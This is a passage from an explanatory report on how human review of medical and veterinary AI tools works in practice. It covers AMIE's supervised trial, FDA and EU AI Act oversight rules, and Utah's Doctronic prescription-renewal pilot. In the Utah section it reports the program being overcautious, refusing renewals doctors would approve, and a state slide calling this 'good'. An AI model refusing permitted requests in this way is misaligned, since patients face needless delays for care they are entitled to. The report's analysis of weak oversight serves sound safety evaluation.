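Brodeur and colleagues call the arrangement "resource intensive" and defend it as a gold standard for research. That is reasonable for a first study with real patients, but making it permanent would defeat one of the main purposes of such a chatbot, which is to relieve a shortage of doctors.

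Supervision may also stop working as the model improves, because supervisors who rarely find mistakes may stop paying attention. If a supervisor watched 15 chats a day and had something to correct in three of every 100, a correction would come up about once every two working days. A chat that needed stopping might not come up for weeks. The seven supervisors in Boston watched an average of about 14 chats each, too few for boredom to set in, so the study can't show whether their attention would have lasted. Both versions of AMIE also ran on Gemini models that Google has since replaced, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes.

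Having doctors watch only the chats most likely to go wrong would cost less, but a clinic couldn't use AMIE's confidence to pick them. AMIE's confidence rose during the conversations whether or not its diagnoses were right, and higher confidence was not associated with higher accuracy. The clinic could instead choose by complaint, for example by having a doctor watch every chat with a patient who books for chest pain. This would miss a patient who books for a sore shoulder and mentions chest pain later, unless the software could call in a doctor during the chat.

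The clinician at the appointment was meant to be a second reader, but clinicians didn't always read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. They returned a survey for 60 of the 98 patients, and in 16 of those surveys they said they hadn't had a chance to read either document beforehand. Research staff had to email the documents, so a link to the clinic's record system would probably help. Clinicians who did read the documents found them helpful in 33 of 44 cases and thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. Some supervisors warned that clinicians might rely too much on AMIE or fix on its first suggestions.

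### Other deployments

Brodeur and colleagues describe how clinicians oversee several other chatbots. A doctor has to rate every reply from Mo, a chatbot from the health company Alan, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate or suggests an immediate danger. Hippocratic AI gives its agents only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and the agents can hand over to nurses.

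Mo's rule is a compromise. The doctor doesn't have to sit through the conversation, and 15 minutes is soon enough to correct most bad advice, but it may be too late for someone who is having a stroke and has put the phone down after a reassuring answer.

Brodeur and colleagues say that Mo and Therabot also had low rates of safety intervention, but give no figures. Reports of how often clinicians change a chatbot's triage or diagnosis in routine use are hard to find.

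Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger test of AMIE's approach with Included Health, a US healthcare provider. Google says the study has launched. Randomization should provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. If the researchers also recorded every change clinicians made and had other doctors independently judge a sample of the cases, they could estimate how many errors the reviewers caught and how many they introduced.

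## Laws and professional rules that rely on a human check

Google and its partner hospital decided how closely doctors would supervise AMIE in a study. For tools on the market, regulators and professional bodies can set requirements for supervision. Many of their rules require that a qualified person be able to check the output, but none of the rules covered here requires anyone to measure how many errors that person catches.

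### A British framework for veterinary AI

The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance's *AI Provider Information Framework for Veterinary Practice* (2026) lists what companies should tell vets about their AI tools. The Royal College of Veterinary Surgeons (RCVS), which regulates British vets, leads the Alliance with Digital Practice, a communications platform for vets. According to the RCVS's *Transparency Alliance consults the veterinary professions on responsible AI framework*, vets, developers, insurers, educators and animal owners, among others, contributed to the framework over 18 months.

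The framework is a non-binding draft of best practice, dated June 2026. The consultation on it closed on 6 July, and no final version appears to have been published since.

The Alliance proposes three risk bands. Low-risk tools do administrative work such as booking appointments. Moderate-risk tools affect clinical records or workflow, but a vet clearly makes the decision. High-risk tools influence or produce triage, diagnosis or treatment, or act with some autonomy. Each company chooses the band for its own product, and the practice is supposed to check that choice.

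A program that suggests diagnoses to a vet could fit either of the upper two bands, moderate or high risk, since it influences a diagnosis but leaves the decision to the vet. The Alliance's table sets different requirements for these two bands on only one of the 23 kinds of information the framework covers, the evidence base. A company that put its triage tool in the moderate band could give a less detailed account of peer-reviewed studies and independent reviews, which a cautious practice would probably most want to read.

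For diagnostic tools, the Alliance wants sensitivity (called recall in the first section), specificity (the share of healthy animals the tool correctly clears) and predictive values, along with how common the disease was in the test population. How common the disease is affects how often a positive result is right. If a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, half of its positive results are right when 10% of the animals have the disease, but only about one in twelve is right when 1% have it. For triage tools, practices should ask how the tool handles "the emergency it must never miss", which is more useful than asking about its overall accuracy.

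The company should also state the minimum competence of the person who oversees the tool, and that person must be able to challenge its output. Where the output leads toward a diagnosis, the overseer should be a vet. The Alliance doesn't say that the overseer should be a vet for triage, which in many practices starts with whoever answers the phone.

The Veterinary AI Transparency Alliance warns about automation bias and says that review reduces risk only if it is "real, not tokenistic". It says companies should disclose whether their tool shows uncertainty, makes the user pause, allows automatic acceptance and flags doubtful cases. These features may well help, but a company can describe them all without knowing whether vets catch more errors. The Alliance could add one line to its framework asking companies how many planted errors vets found when they used the tool.

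British vets have binding duties under the RCVS's Code of Professional Conduct. The Code doesn't mention AI, but the RCVS's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in practice* explains how the Code's principles apply to it. Vets remain responsible for their decisions, must not wholly delegate clinical decisions to a tool, and should examine the tool's output as critically as they would a research paper. The RCVS's *Standards and Advice* (2026) dates this advice to April 2026 and says the committee behind it wanted to avoid "additional, onerous obligations".

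The advice therefore requires a responsible person who knows enough to judge the output, but it does not require evidence that the person's judgment works. The comparison with a research paper is also optimistic, because a vet can read a paper later but may have only a minute or two for a triage message. In January 2026 the British Veterinary Association called for active regulation of veterinary AI tools and for developers to publish their validation data.

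None of this covers an owner who asks ChatGPT about a limping dog, because the framework is for tools that vets use and the Code applies to vets and veterinary nurses.

### Animals in US law

US rules for animal care rely mainly on the vet. A vet generally needs a veterinarian-client-patient relationship before diagnosing or treating an animal. Under the federal definition, the vet has taken responsibility for medical judgments about the animal, and the client has agreed to follow instructions. The vet must also know the animal well enough, from a recent examination or timely visits to where it lives, to make at least a preliminary diagnosis, and must be available if the treatment goes wrong.

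The federal definition of a veterinarian-client-patient relationship applies to certain uses of drugs, such as giving an animal an approved medicine in a way the label doesn't cover. States set their own rules for veterinary practice in general, and some, including California, let a vet establish the relationship over video.

Software can't form a veterinarian-client-patient relationship, and a vet who has only read a chatbot's summary doesn't meet the federal definition of one. Requiring this relationship therefore prevents many prescriptions from being based on a bad chatbot answer alone. It offers much less protection in triage, because the American Veterinary Medical Association's telehealth guidelines don't require the relationship for teletriage, which means advising an owner remotely on how urgently an animal needs care.

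The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review veterinary devices, including software, before they are sold, though it can act against those that are unsafe or have misleading labels. So the law requires a vet for some decisions without requiring proof that the software works or that the vet would notice its errors.

Without approval files, outsiders must rely on what companies choose to publish. Brundage's *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* scored the public documents of commercial veterinary AI products on a 25-point scale adapted partly from FDA guidelines. The audit excluded tools sold directly to consumers, which have the least professional oversight.

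### The US exemption for software a doctor can check

In human medicine, US law treats software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device unless an exemption applies. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't process medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
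3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026 version) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Unlike the law, the guidance isn't binding, but a company that ignores it takes a risk.

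For software to meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use it and for which patients, list the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and note any that are missing. In one of the agency's examples, a program that ranks depression treatments fails the condition because it doesn't provide the full studies behind its ranking or identify the ones that best match the patient.

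The FDA also doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from device regulation, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases when someone has to act quickly. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can therefore be exempt, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. A program that tells staff whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre is also regulated as a device.

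The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical. This is a problem for triage software, which has to determine how urgent each case is. A headache may come from tension or a bleed in the brain, and nobody knows which until someone has assessed it. A triage tool for nurses would therefore probably count as a device if its cases could include emergencies.

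The exemption depends on what the reviewer can see. The FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it doesn't ask them to show that doctors reject wrong recommendations. The dermatology assistant CORA showed doctors the passages behind its answers, much in line with the fourth condition, but some doctors still replaced a correct answer with CORA's wrong one. The FDA doesn't review exempt software as a device, so the doctor's check takes the place of that review.

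The exemption is defensible because doctors have always used textbooks and drug-interaction lists that no regulator approved, and because full device review of every program it covers would delay useful ones. Unlike a textbook, though, the software can present a conclusion about a particular patient. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. The British framework lists "confident single answers" as a red flag because users may accept them by default.

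### Why patient chatbots fall outside the exemption

A tool that advises patients or caregivers fails the third condition, even if its recommendations are well explained, because its user isn't a health care professional. The FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device. This makes sense given the Oxford trial, where lay users were barely better than chance at choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

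Software that counts as a device doesn't always need approval, however. Under older policies, the agency doesn't enforce the requirements for some lower-risk software, and it says it will keep applying those policies to tools for patients. Whether a general chatbot is a device depends on its intended use, so OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment may help the company legally. Covington lists consumer tools among the subjects that the new guidance doesn't address.

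The exemption requires a competent reviewer, but tools for patients don't have one, even though they most need a check. The guidance doesn't specify what should replace the reviewer.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight more directly. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, a category that includes AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, as well as systems for triaging emergency patients. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

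- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 also requires the hospital or other organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these provisions cover much of the formula from the first section. Understanding the system and interpreting its output relate to d, the chance of noticing an error, and the power to override or stop the system relates to c, the chance of correcting it.

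Article 14 of the EU AI Act treats automation bias mainly as something overseers should be aware of. Awareness is a weak remedy, since even doctors trained to evaluate language models did worse when some of the advice was wrong. The article also doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors or require developers to measure one. A strict assessor could argue that oversight can't be called "effective" without such a measurement, though the wording doesn't compel that reading. Technical standards might eventually require one.

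For certain systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, the Act requires a stronger check that it does not require for medical tools: two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 was due to apply to emergency triage systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. A package of changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025 moves these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. For most medical tools, August 2028 is therefore the date to plan for. Veterinary tools are outside both groups because EU medical device law covers only devices for people.

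### Utah's shrinking review

Utah is testing a human check that shrinks over time. In January 2026 the state agreed to let a program from Doctronic renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. This is a narrower task than triage, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the program can't change the treatment, but it must still detect warning signs and escalate. Medical Economics reports that the program looks for new red flags and drug interactions and defers to a clinician when it is uncertain.

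According to the 2026 Associated Press report *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract, which covered 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients who are harmed can still sue.

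Doctors' review of renewals shrinks in three phases. In the first, a doctor checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 patients, although Medical Economics gives the threshold as 250 decisions in each drug class. In the second phase, according to Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefit manager, doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients after the renewal goes to the pharmacy, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will sample 10% of cases. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. Some of the differences between sources may reflect changes to the plan, which the contract lets the state amend in writing.

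The trial was still in its first phase after seven months. Fierce Healthcare gives results for the first five:

| Program's decision | Share of requests | Doctors agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% |
| Don't renew | 28% | 69% |

When the first doctor didn't approve a recommended renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. In most of the remaining disagreements, the program was too cautious and refused a renewal that the doctor would have approved, which matters less for safety.

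If 1,000 patients made one request each and the rates stayed the same, the 3% that neither doctor approved on the information the program had gathered would amount to about 22 renewals. One version of phase two would review a 10% sample, which would include about two of them. The other would review every case, including all 22, but the patients would already have the medicine. Many of these renewals might still be fine, because the doctors had asked for more information and not found a definite error.

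Utah collects more evidence than the other rules require. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report every month how often its doctors agree with the program, and also to report complaints and any harm it learns of. But the agreement rate doesn't show how many errors the doctors catch. Suppose they query 9 of every 100 renewals the program recommends, so agreement is 91%. If those 9 are the only wrong recommendations, no error gets through. If 6 recommendations are wrong and the doctors query only 2 of them, along with 7 sound ones, 4 errors get through.

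If the state uses agreement between doctors and the program to decide when to reduce review, careless reviewers could bring the reduction forward, because a doctor who approves everything always agrees with the program. The reviewing doctors in the published data also work with Doctronic. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could test whether the doctors catch errors by adding some deliberately faulty recommendations to their queue. It would have to do so before phase one ends, while doctors still review the program's recommendations before they reach the pharmacy.

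The other early signs are fairly good. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said nobody had reported a serious safety incident and the disagreements analysed so far carried at most a minor-to-moderate risk. By the rule of three, however, seeing no serious harm in 250 patients would be consistent with a true rate as high as 1.2%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, calls the program's overcaution "good" and says doctors agree with the program as often as they agree with each other. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the program to approve more requests. That would spare patients some needless delays, but it would also send fewer doubtful cases to a doctor just as routine review shrinks.

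In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial to be suspended immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill. This is a fair point, but the trial is designed to remove that safeguard. The two sides have since set up a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 further proposals.

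Utah has already approved three new trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes a Nolla Health program that writes first prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review. A first prescription is riskier than a renewal because no clinician has yet chosen the drug for that patient. Some acne medicines are unsafe in pregnancy, so the program has to ask about it. Once physicians review only a sample of prescriptions, there may be no doctor to notice if the program fails to ask.
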